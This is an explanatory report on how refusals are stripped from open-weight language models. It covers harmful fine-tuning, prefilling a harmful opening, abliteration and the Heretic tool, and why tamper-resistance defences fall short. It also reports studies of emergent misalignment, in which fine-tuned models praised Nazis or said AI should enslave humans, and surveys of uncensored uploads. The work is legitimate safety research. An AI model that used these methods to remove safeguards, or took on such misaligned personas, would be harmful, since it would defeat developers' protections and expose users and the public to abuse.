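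The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the modified one refused five. On a second benchmark, the modified model refused five of 520 requests. When the researchers added 103 requests about copyright, a topic missing from the fine-tuning data, it still refused only 1.9 per cent of the total. With a simple jailbreak, the original Llama 2 models still refused 35 to 55 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning was therefore worth the effort compared with that jailbreak, although better ones exist.

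A reply without a refusal can still be useless. Lermen and colleagues mostly counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, though a person also read all 886 replies from the 70-billion-parameter model to catch refusals the search had missed. Yang and colleagues had people grade the content of the modified Llama 2's replies. The graders rated 76 per cent as extremely harmful and another 18 per cent as very harmful. These ratings are based on the text alone, since nobody tried to use the advice.

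### What the modified models lose

The modified models kept nearly all of their general ability. Yang and colleagues tested each of their eight models before and after the change on six standard tests, which covered knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, languages, reading and common sense. No model's average score fell by more than one point, and one model's rose by 2.6. Scores on single tests changed more. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, for example, fell from 43.1 to 40.6 per cent on school mathematics. The 70-billion-parameter model that Lermen and colleagues modified went from 62 to 63 per cent on MMLU, a general knowledge test, which is probably noise.

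This fits the idea of safety training as a thin wrapper, and it means that a capable model stays capable after its refusals are removed. Careless or excessive training can still do damage. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 solely to be as harmful as possible, and its score on a harder version of MMLU fell from 59 to 18 per cent, leaving a model that agreed to every request but was not much help.

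### Why so few examples are enough

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) traces the weakness to the opening words of a reply. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1 per cent of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers forced the base version, which had no safety training, to begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its compliance rate fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent. The base model had learned from ordinary writing that a refusal usually follows an opening like this. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect just by making such openings likely.

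To check whether this is what developers' safety training had done, they compared the chat model with its base model at each position in a harmful answer. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

D = Σ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

The sum runs over every possible next token v, P is the chat model's probability for that token, and Q is the base model's. If the two models agree, D is zero. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the chat model gives them probabilities of 99 and 1 per cent and the base model gives them 10 and 90 per cent, D is about 2.2. The researchers found that D was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer has begun, a chat model continues it much as the base model would. When the researchers supplied the first few tokens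 of a harmful answer themselves, compliance rose from near zero to over 50 per cent.

They suggest two reasons why training turns out this way. First, people who write safety examples do not write replies that start helping with a crime and then stop. Second, reinforcement learning grades the model on its own replies, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, there are almost no bad continuations left to correct.

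Fine-tuning then undoes the change mainly in the opening of the answer, where it is concentrated. The chat model assigns a very low probability to the opening of a compliant answer and a fairly high probability to the rest, so the training formula given earlier makes the largest corrections to the opening. Qi and colleagues tracked this process by training step, which is a single round of small changes to the weights. Llama 2 7B Chat's compliance rate rose from 1.5 per cent at the start to 22.4 per cent after two steps, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six.

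*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that refusal depends on one direction in a chat model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text, and that suppressing this direction disables most refusals. Abliteration builds on this finding. However, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) finds distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, and reports that some components of refusal remain after one direction is removed.

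If the problem is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, training that also affects later tokens might help. Qi and colleagues trained a model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made it more resistant to several jailbreaks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training scheme that, between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply, suppresses harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference tuning. Both methods help against a user who controls only the prompt or the first words of the answer, but someone who controls the weights can keep training until the later tokens change as well.

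### TamperBench

By 2026 researchers had proposed dozens of defences against harmful fine-tuning and had tested them in different ways. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on 21 open-weight models. These were base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist attack.

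They attacked every model in nine ways. Six attacks fine-tuned it on harmful examples, including some in other languages and some that used jailbreak techniques. Two fine-tuned it on only harmless data, to imitate accidental damage. One disturbed the model's internal calculations as it ran, without changing its weights. For each combination of model and attack, they ran 40 trials to find the settings that did the most harm, as a determined attacker might.

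They scored the results with StrongREJECT, which marks each reply to a harmful request from 0 to 1 according to whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. An average of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean that 85 per cent of replies complied. They also discarded any version that had lost more than a tenth of its original score on MMLU-Pro, the harder knowledge test mentioned above, so that a model ruined by the attack wouldn't count as successfully modified.

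All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the most effective attack against each. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. One of the jailbreak-inspired methods was the most effective against 14 of the 21, with an average of 0.84, but plain LoRA fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.81, so an attacker gains little from the more specialised method. Fine-tuning on the harmless data also raised scores, but by less.

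Some of these models were not very safe even before they were modified. Mistral 7B Instruct, for example, already scored 0.64. The base models' scores probably rose partly because the models learned to answer questions at all. The clearest evidence comes from models like Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had substantial safety training and still reached 0.88.

The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the 21 as among the most popular open-weight models. This description is generous, since five are research variants of one model and all are small by current standards. Larger models were no more resistant in a shorter follow-up. After LoRA fine-tuning on harmful examples, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 scored 0.86 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.93, both higher than the scores of their 8-billion-parameter relatives under the same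 kind of attack.

### Training models to resist tampering

Any defence for an open-weight model has to be in the weights before release. In one approach, the developer simulates harmful fine-tuning during training, adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack achieves less, and repeats the process. Another approach, called circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful requests disrupt its internal activations and it cannot produce a coherent answer.

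*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a version of the rehearsal method, and presented it as the first to withstand rigorous attack. Hossain and colleagues found that TAR lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's worst score only from 0.88 to 0.76. Even before any attack, the defended model answered just 18 per cent of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with about 45 per cent for the ordinary version, a drop that would deter developers from releasing it. Most of the drop came from wrong answers, and the rest from answers in the wrong format.

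The researchers also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models, then attacked the resulting 21 models. Two of the defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7 and 9 per cent, roughly the level of guessing, and the models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness under deliberate attack. Four others left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended model's on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen 3 8B. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

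This gap between first reports and later tests is common. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers have found that the best defences last for several hundred. Methods meant to make a model "unlearn" a subject are also fragile. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that others have reversed them by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. A developer can prepare only for the attacks it thinks of, and an attacker who has the finished model can keep trying others until something works.

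The defences did better against weaker attacks. In one test, Hossain and colleagues allowed at most 64 training steps on data that was only 2 per cent harmful. Booster, a defence they had tuned for this setting, cut Qwen 3 8B's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but reduced the Llama 3 8B base model's score only from 0.56 to 0.41. A company might face similar conditions if it fine-tunes on customer messages that include a few harmful ones. Tamper-resistant training could therefore prevent some accidents, which are probably the more common problem for businesses, even if it cannot stop a determined attacker.

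Because refusals may not survive release, developers need to know what a model will do without them. Lermen and colleagues recommended in 2023 that developers test this before publishing weights. Almost two years later, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that the leading open-weight developers were doing so comprehensively.

### Filtering the pretraining data

The defences described so far are mostly meant to suppress something the model has already learned. A developer can instead remove the relevant text before training, as OpenAI did with hazardous biology for its gpt-oss models. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They removed text about biology that could be relevant to weapons, and measured the effect with a public set of questions that serve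 as a safe proxy for such knowledge.

The filter began with a list of technical terms. Any document containing at least two went to a classifier, which decided whether to remove it. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed all such documents, 8.42 per cent of the main training data. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of other subjects.

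The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models substantially resisted this, for more than ten times as long as earlier defences had lasted. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles did not give the filtered models the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking.

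The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and someone who can run 100 steps can usually run more. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. They note that the biology texts they used came from a project whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and those texts were fairly harmless. An attacker would need more dangerous material and the expertise to select it.

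The filtered models also answered well when the researchers put a scientific abstract containing the answer into the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining the abstract with fine-tuning defeated every defence they tried. This weakness may matter less than it seems, because a person who already has the right document gets less help from the model. A bigger limitation is that the models were small, had no instruction tuning, and were well behind the best models of their size. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it cannot protect models that have already been released.

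### Why hateful text is harder to filter out

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works less well for hate speech than for biology, which would limit its use against GPT-4chan and its successors. Weapons-related biology consists of precise facts found in a small share of documents, while toxicity is a tendency that requires no precise knowledge. An insult can consist entirely of common words, and racist stereotypes appear in novels, court reports and histories of racism that no developer would want to remove.

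A hateful style is also very easy to teach a model again, since anyone can download the free dataset that Kilcher used. Some hateful material is closer to specialised knowledge, such as coded slang or the details of an old conspiracy theory. A filter might keep a model from learning this material for a while, but anyone could teach it using the same free archives.

Some experimental evidence supports this view. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content. These models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and a few examples in the prompt could also bypass their safeguards. Bengio and colleagues likewise conclude that filtering may be better at preventing complex harms, such as help with weapons, than at eliminating offensive text, although they cite only one study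 for each half of the comparison.

The models filtered for toxicity and those filtered for biology differed in more than subject, which weakens the comparison. The toxicity models had fewer than 2 billion parameters, and the two groups used different filters and tests. O'Brien and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis. A proper test would remove hateful text and weapons-related biology from otherwise identical models, then measure how much fine-tuning it takes to bring each back. The argument is probably right even without that test, mainly because the biology data is so much harder to get. An attacker would have to assemble expert material, which is a real obstacle, but could get hateful text by downloading 4chan.

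### When toxic training data helps

Filtering toxic text out of training data may even make a model harder to detoxify. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of 4chan posts, from none up to 25 per cent. The posts came from the dataset that Kilcher had used. They then tried several ways of detoxifying each model. The table gives average toxicity scores out of 100 on ToxiGen prompts.

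| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10 per cent 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, but after every treatment it was less toxic. The difference was greatest with steering, which shifts a model's activations away from toxicity as it generates text. With steering, the benefit of 4chan data peaked at about 10 per cent of the training data.

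Li and colleagues explain this by how neatly a model represents toxicity internally. A model has to store more concepts than it has independent directions to put them in, so some of the directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

Here v is a direction of length one, and the dot product is 0 for two directions at right angles and 1 for two that coincide. Suppose toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the concept of religion. Moving the model one unit away from toxicity then also moves it 0.8 units along the religion direction, and it may start writing strangely about religion. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect is a quarter as large. In a tiny artificial model, the researchers found that a rare concept became less entangled as they added more examples of it. In the 1-billion-parameter models,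 simple classifiers applied to the activations recognised toxicity slightly but reliably better if the model had been trained on 4chan data.

Weak steering barely affected the 4chan-trained model's ability to predict ordinary text. Strong steering, which produced the score of 2.6, reduced that ability considerably, and by more than it did in the clean model. The researchers also tried automated jailbreaks on the strongly steered models. These succeeded on 46 per cent of 200 prompts for the clean model and 38.5 per cent for the 4chan-trained one, a difference small enough to be chance.

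The finding is most useful to the developer of a closed model, who can keep the steering switched on. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave it off and use the model that scored 49.5 instead of 41.4. Preference tuning becomes part of the weights, and it also worked better after exposure to 4chan, but Li and colleagues did not test whether its effect survives harmful fine-tuning. It might not, because chat models also have a fairly clear internal direction for refusal, which makers of uncensored models use to remove refusals. A model with a clear direction for toxicity might be just as easy to push toward abuse.

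## Measurements of toxic output after fine-tuning

Most of the experiments described so far measured whether a model would carry out a harmful request. Far fewer researchers have measured whether a modified model writes hateful text without being asked, the behavior that made GPT-4chan notorious. The closest study, from the Oxford Internet Institute, is *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024), which measured the toxicity rates of 28 small open-weight models. Some were released by Google, Meta or Microsoft, and the rest were versions that other people had modified and shared on Hugging Face.

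Each model received the same 2,400 prompts. Two thousand came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web, with 1,000 chosen at random and 1,000 for their high severe-toxicity scores. The other 400 were divided equally among race, gender, age and religion. Each model wrote up to 50 tokens in reply, always choosing the most probable next token. A hate-speech classifier scored each reply from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counted as toxic. The classifier's definition of hate is abuse aimed at a group characteristic such as ethnic origin or religion, so in principle it should ignore ordinary swearing.

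### Toxicity after harmless fine-tuning

The researchers first compared four base models with the instruction-tuned versions that Google and Meta had made from them. (Microsoft had not released base versions of its Phi models.) They then used LoRA to fine-tune all six instruction-tuned models on the roughly 15,000 harmless examples in Dolly, which Qi and colleagues had also used. The table gives the percentage of the 2,400 outputs that the classifier marked as toxic.

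| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0 | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | – | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | – | 3.9 | 6.4 |

The developers' own training made all four models less toxic, and fine-tuning on Dolly made five of the six more toxic again. Gemma-2B changed the most, from 26 toxic outputs to 211. Of the 185 additional toxic outputs, 131 were replies to the severely toxic prompts, 32 to the random prompts, and 22 to the prompts about race, gender, age and religion. Its toxicity rate on the random prompts rose from 0.5 to 3.7 per cent, even though Dolly contains no deliberately toxic text.

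Llama-2 was the exception. According to the paper's text, its toxicity fell by 0.1 percentage points, but the figures in the paper's table, 6.3 and 5.8 per cent (about 150 and 140 outputs), differ by 0.5 points. Either change is too small to mean much.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the increases. If fine-tuning makes a model forget its safety training, its toxicity should move back toward the base model's rate. If the model is instead picking up patterns from the new data, different models trained on the same data should end up at similar rates. The results fit both explanations about equally well. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B ended up just below their base rates, which is consistent with forgetting, but Gemma-2B ended up well above its base rate. The six models' rates also became more similar, ranging from 0.6 to 6.3 per cent before fine-tuning on Dolly and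 from 5.8 to 8.8 per cent after. However, the base models also had similar rates, so forgetting could have produced this too.

### Uncensored models and hateful models

The last comparison covered 12 models that other people had fine-tuned, two from each of the same six models. The researchers chose popular ones, mostly meant to improve performance in a particular language or remove refusals. People had downloaded the 12 more than 60,000 times in the previous month, and none of the makers had published safety test results with their models.

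Two of the 12 were uncensored models, and their results were very different. An uncensored version of Llama-2 produced toxic text in 10 per cent of its outputs (239), compared with 6.3 per cent (about 150) for Meta's chat model. An abliterated version of Gemma-2-2B did so in 0.8 per cent (18), compared with 0.6 per cent (15) for Google's original, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

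This is probably because the two makers changed different things. Abliteration involves no new text, so it should not cause a model that rarely wrote abuse unprompted to start doing so. Fine-tuning on conversations also changes how the model writes, in ways that depend on the conversations. But this comparison covers only one model of each kind, and the two were made from different original models. A proper test would apply both methods to the same model.

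Some models not advertised as uncensored were just as toxic. One variant of Phi-3-mini reached 10 per cent, up from 3.5. A German-language version of Llama-3.1-8B produced less toxic text than the original on the severe prompts (5.7 per cent compared with 7.2), while a Chinese-language version produced more (10.2 per cent). A label such as "uncensored" or "German" therefore does not reliably indicate how toxic a model is.

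In sets of 100 prompts each, the uncensored Llama-2 produced fewer toxic outputs than Meta's chat model on race (10 compared with 12), gender (8 compared with 15) and age (7 compared with 9), but more on religion (15 compared with 8). With so few prompts, differences of this size could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show which groups a modified model is most likely to insult.

Fine-tuning can also make a model comply with more requests for hate speech without making its replies more toxic on average. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on the Dolly dataset and asked them for hate speech. The researchers scored the replies that were not refusals with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. Llama complied with more requests after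 fine-tuning, but the average toxicity of its scored replies hardly changed. Mistral's average toxicity rose, and some of its replies were extremely abusive.

One test request asked for political insults to use at a family dinner. Mistral wrote a list of crude insults, which scored 0.90. Llama replied with a mild complaint about the economy, which scored 0.04. The benchmark counted both as compliance. A high compliance rate therefore shows that a model will try to write hate speech, but what it writes may be mild.

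### How much the results vary

Fraser and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada mainly wanted to know whether such measurements are repeatable. They fine-tuned the two models on Dolly and Alpaca and saved 150 versions during training. Each version answered 440 harmful requests. They repeated every training run five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines chance details such as the order of the examples.

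Changing only the random seed noticeably changed how often a model complied. The largest difference was for Llama trained on Dolly, which complied with 73 per cent of the 440 requests with one seed and 82 per cent with another. Llama complied with somewhat more requests at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, while Mistral showed no clear difference. A single model could also give different answers to the same request. When asked to insult Asian students, one version of Llama scolded the user on one occasion and attacked the students on another.

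The training data mattered more than any of this. When the researchers kept the questions in Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones Llama had written, compliance rose much less. The damage seems to come from learning unfamiliar answers, not simply from the training procedure.

Compliance still rose in every run on the original datasets, so random variation doesn't explain the main effect. The paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned but links to their base versions, so it is unclear how much safety training they had before fine-tuning. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini complied with fewer requests after fine-tuning, probably because the company adds safeguards to the process.

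The Oxford study trained one Dolly version of each model and tested it once, so these results suggest that some of the differences it found could be due to the random seed. The increase from 26 toxic outputs to 211 is probably too large to explain this way, but the difference between the Chinese version of Llama-3.1-8B and its original (5.5 and 4.1 per cent) might disappear if the model were trained again.

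The Oxford group, with several new members, has since run a much larger study that measured compliance with harmful requests instead of toxicity. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, translated 1,000 harmless examples into eight other languages and tested 357 models, with three seeds for each combination. The same examples had opposite effects on different models. Gemma 3 1B complied with 30.2 per cent of harmful English requests before fine-tuning, 65.5 per cent after fine-tuning in English and 76.8 per cent after fine-tuning in Hindi. Qwen3 0.6B's compliance fell from 83.2 per cent to 69.8 per cent after fine-tuning in English and 36.5 per cent after fine-tuning in Hindi, perhaps because it had become worse at answering anything. One version of Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned in Portuguese, complied with four times as many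 harmful Portuguese requests as before, but someone who tested it only in English would have missed the problem.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model somewhat more toxic, and fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data can cause harmful behavior in unrelated areas. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming after they fine-tuned it on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model said that AI should enslave humans (Fortune, 2025) and expressed admiration for Nazis (OECD, *Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not occur when they trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code presented as educational material.

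GPT-4o is a closed model, but the effect also occurs in open-weight ones. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They asked each model eight unrelated, open-ended questions 30 times each. Each model gave between 40 and 84 misaligned answers out of 240 (16.7 to 35 per cent). After training on good advice from the same fields, no model gave more than one misaligned answer.

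A second language model graded the answers behind these percentages, and it could mark an answer down for suggesting fraud or a dangerous treatment as well as for praising Hitler. The percentages are therefore not toxicity rates, and none of the published rates shows how many answers were bigoted. The experiments show that a model can start making hateful statements without any hateful training data, but not that it does so often.

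OpenAI researchers have proposed that the training strengthens a character that the model can already play. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a direction in GPT-4o's activations that they called a "toxic persona". Pushing the original model along this direction made it misaligned, and pushing a misaligned model the other way suppressed the misalignment. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, so it can't just be a loss of refusals. Training on only 200 harmless examples fully suppressed it in the model trained on insecure code.

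Vetter and colleagues found similar directions in all four of their open-weight models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering the model along just one of these directions produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, more often than the harmful fine-tuning had. They traced the directions to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause the effect, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from them did. This suggests that the form of the training data matters as well as its subject.

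Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model adopts an evil persona. They used the model's representations from before the harmful fine-tuning to measure how similar each test question was to the training data. The less similar a question was, the less evil the answer after training, with an average rank correlation between dissimilarity and evil of −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). A model that had become evil in general should give evil answers even to dissimilar questions. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content reduced the effect by 52.5 per cent on average.

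The two accounts may be compatible, since a character could be stronger in some contexts than in others. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the effect as broad but uneven. The effect is probably not very stable, either. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that models seemed to recover almost at once when trained on good examples, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. But better pretraining data does not seem to prevent the effect. *Alignment Pretraining* tested four models with different pretraining data, and all became misaligned after harmful fine-tuning.

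Training on bigoted text is a simpler way to make a bigoted model than inducing emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment matters more to hosts and to companies that sell fine-tuning, because a training set of insecure code contains no slurs for a filter to detect.

### What a toxicity classifier gets wrong

Any toxicity rate depends on the classifier that produced it. Let p be the true share of toxic outputs, s the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is then

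measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose, using invented but not extreme figures, that the classifier in the Oxford study caught 80 per cent of toxic outputs and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless ones. A model that never wrote anything toxic would still have about 24 of 2,400 outputs flagged, almost as many as the 26 from the original Gemma-2B. Gemma-2B's true toxicity rate would then be about 0.1 per cent before fine-tuning and about 10 per cent after fine-tuning on Dolly. The increase in percentage points would be close to the one in the table, but the rate would have risen about ninetyfold, not eightfold. Quoting the rates is therefore safer than saying that toxicity rose eightfold.

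The calculation also assumes that the classifier makes the same mistakes before and after fine-tuning. If the new model swears more, or quotes its prompts more often, f may rise even if the model is no more hateful. In the exchange about Asian students, for example, the reply that scolded the user for xenophobia scored 0.55 on Perspective and the one that attacked the students scored 0.65, so both would count as toxic with a threshold of 0.5. The Oxford researchers used a different classifier, which may do better or worse on such cases.

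Cutting outputs off at 50 tokens is another problem, because a chat model can easily use that many tokens on a polite introduction, and any abuse that came later would go uncounted. If fine-tuning made a model more direct, its measured toxicity rate could rise just because the abuse now came before the cutoff.

The choice of models and prompts also limits the results. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier. More than 40 per cent of the prompts were severely toxic, which is not typical of ordinary use. The rates are useful for comparing models on the same test, but they can't be used to predict how often a user would see hateful text.

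### Toxic words and biased decisions

A classifier that looks for abuse will also miss politely worded discrimination. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four open-weight models on 1,000 questions and answers about subjects such as animal breeding, where choosing by sex is normal. They then asked them about gender equality among people. The share of unacceptable answers rose from 0.6–3.4 per cent before fine-tuning to 29.2–51.1 per cent after it. On three general safety tests, the same models did about as well as before.

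They also found the problem in Dolly, the dataset from the Oxford study. Some of its questions involve picking from a list, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. The researchers fine-tuned models on 391 such examples, then asked them which job applicants to avoid if you don't want an unreliable employee, with disabled and immigrant applicants among the options. These models gave more unfair answers than models trained on 391 random examples from Dolly. An answer that names a group to avoid can contain no rude words, so it could easily get a low toxicity score.

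The test questions closely followed the structure of the training questions, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. Once the researchers knew the source of the problem, they removed the effect of the animal-breeding examples by adding 25 good answers about gender equality to the training data, but adding thousands of general safety examples did not reliably work.

Removing refusals does not remove bias. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, compared two open-weight models with their abliterated versions on questions about Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature and so has a stake in the subject, but the method is sound. Each test item pairs a statement of Taiwan's position with one of Beijing's, and the score is

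d = P(yes to Taiwan's statement) − P(yes to Beijing's statement)

A score of 1 means complete agreement with Taiwan, and −1 complete agreement with Beijing.

The original Qwen3.8-Flash-Next refused 23 of 27 open questions about 1989, and the abliterated version refused none. Abliteration also moved the model's scores on Taiwan's status toward Taiwan's position by 0.21 to 0.34, depending on the language and script. But its probability of answering yes to "Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China" was still at least 0.77 in English and in both Chinese scripts.

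The other model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, became more likely to say yes in general. Asked in traditional Chinese characters whether Taiwan is a country, it said yes with a probability of 0.22 before abliteration and 0.51 after. Its probability of saying yes to whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic also rose, from 0.42 to 0.60. Its overall score changed by no more than 0.06, because d subtracts one side from the other.

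This also affects tests for racism and sexism. If abliteration makes a model answer yes more often, it will agree with more racist statements, and a test made up only of such statements would show an increase in racism. A test that also included the opposite statements might show no change. Ko's results are about a political dispute, so they are only indirect evidence about race or sex, but the same design would work for those subjects. A researcher could also run the job-applicant comparison described earlier on a model and its abliterated version to see whether the gap between groups grows.

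## Surveys of modified models on public repositories

The studies that measured toxicity and compliance tested at most a few hundred models, many of them made by the researchers themselves. Three surveys have tried to count the uncensored text models that other people publish on Hugging Face and identify who makes them. Their totals range from about 3,500 to about 11,600, mostly because they count different things.

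### The 10a Labs count

The most recent survey is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026. 10a Labs, an AI security company, searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything 15 prolific accounts had published. This produced 17,727 candidate repositories. A repository is a page that holds the files of one model, sometimes in several versions.

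The company then had GPT-5 sort the candidates. GPT-5 rejected 30 per cent as irrelevant and divided the rest into 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets. An original comes from the person who removed the model's refusals, and a compressed copy is someone else's uncensored model repackaged to run on home computers. GPT-5 sorted each candidate only once and nobody checked the results by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

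10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers, who remove refusals from models, and at least 1,011 redistributors, who repackage the results. The two groups are mostly separate, with only 24 per cent of producers also redistributing. Sixty-one per cent of producers published only one uncensored model, while 22 accounts made 31 per cent of all the originals.

### Automated removal

Producers published about 89 originals a month for most of the period, but about 338 a month from November 2025. 10a Labs attributes the increase to Heretic, a free program by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann that automates abliteration. Abliterating a model previously required some knowledge of its internal workings. With Heretic, the process can take just a few minutes, according to Michigan Public. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. About 49 per cent of Heretic's users stopped after one model,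 compared with 69 to 75 per cent of people who used fine-tuning.

Heretic probably doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54 per cent of new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period after its release, about 183 of the 338 monthly originals came from Heretic and 155 from other methods, still well above the earlier 89. Some of the 155 may be unlabelled Heretic models, since 10a Labs could not identify a method for 21 per cent of originals. But production may also have been growing before Heretic's release, which an average over 22 months would not show.

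The number of uploads also overstates the variety available. One account used Heretic on models from 72 families in 79 days, so part of the growth comes from a few people running the same program on whatever developers release. The share of new uncensored uploads based on models of Chinese origin, mainly Alibaba's Qwen, rose from 1 per cent in early 2024 to between 43 and 55 per cent since the spring of 2025. 10a Labs thinks modifiers choose Qwen for its wide availability, because several of the most productive accounts still work mostly on Western models.

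### Why deleting one upload changes little

The 3,471 originals have 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 each. If Hugging Face deletes an original, its copies still work, because each contains a full set of weights at lower precision. The copies are also still uncensored. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 12 compressed models, which answered 68 per cent of harmful prompts, compared with 72 per cent for the models they came from.

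The number of copies per original varies widely. One producer, huihui-ai, made 192 originals, and other accounts made about 1,800 copies of them, or more than nine each. The remaining originals average 1.9 copies, and some presumably have none, in which case deleting the original would remove the model from the site. 10a Labs doesn't give the number of originals without copies. Its ratio of copies to originals may also be slightly too high, because some copies could be of models that appeared before 2024.

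Suppose moderators find and delete a random 80 per cent of uncensored uploads. The probability that they remove every upload of a model is 51 per cent (0.8³) if it has three uploads, but only 11 per cent if it has ten.

Real moderators could do better than this, because copies often keep the original's name and carry tags that link them to it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used such tags to draw family trees of the models on Hugging Face. The tags don't help with copies outside Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models in their study (3,826) on at least one of five other platforms, mostly the Chinese sites OpenCSG and ModelScope. Other copies are on Ollama, a popular program and model library for home computers, and nobody can count those on private disks.

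Redistribution is more concentrated than production, so it looks like a better place to intervene. Three accounts published 4,205 of the 8,164 compressed copies, or 52 per cent. The largest, mradermacher, published 2,905 and takes requests from the public. The second, Triangle104, published 936. The third published 364, and its owner claims to belong to mradermacher's team, so the three accounts may be two operations.

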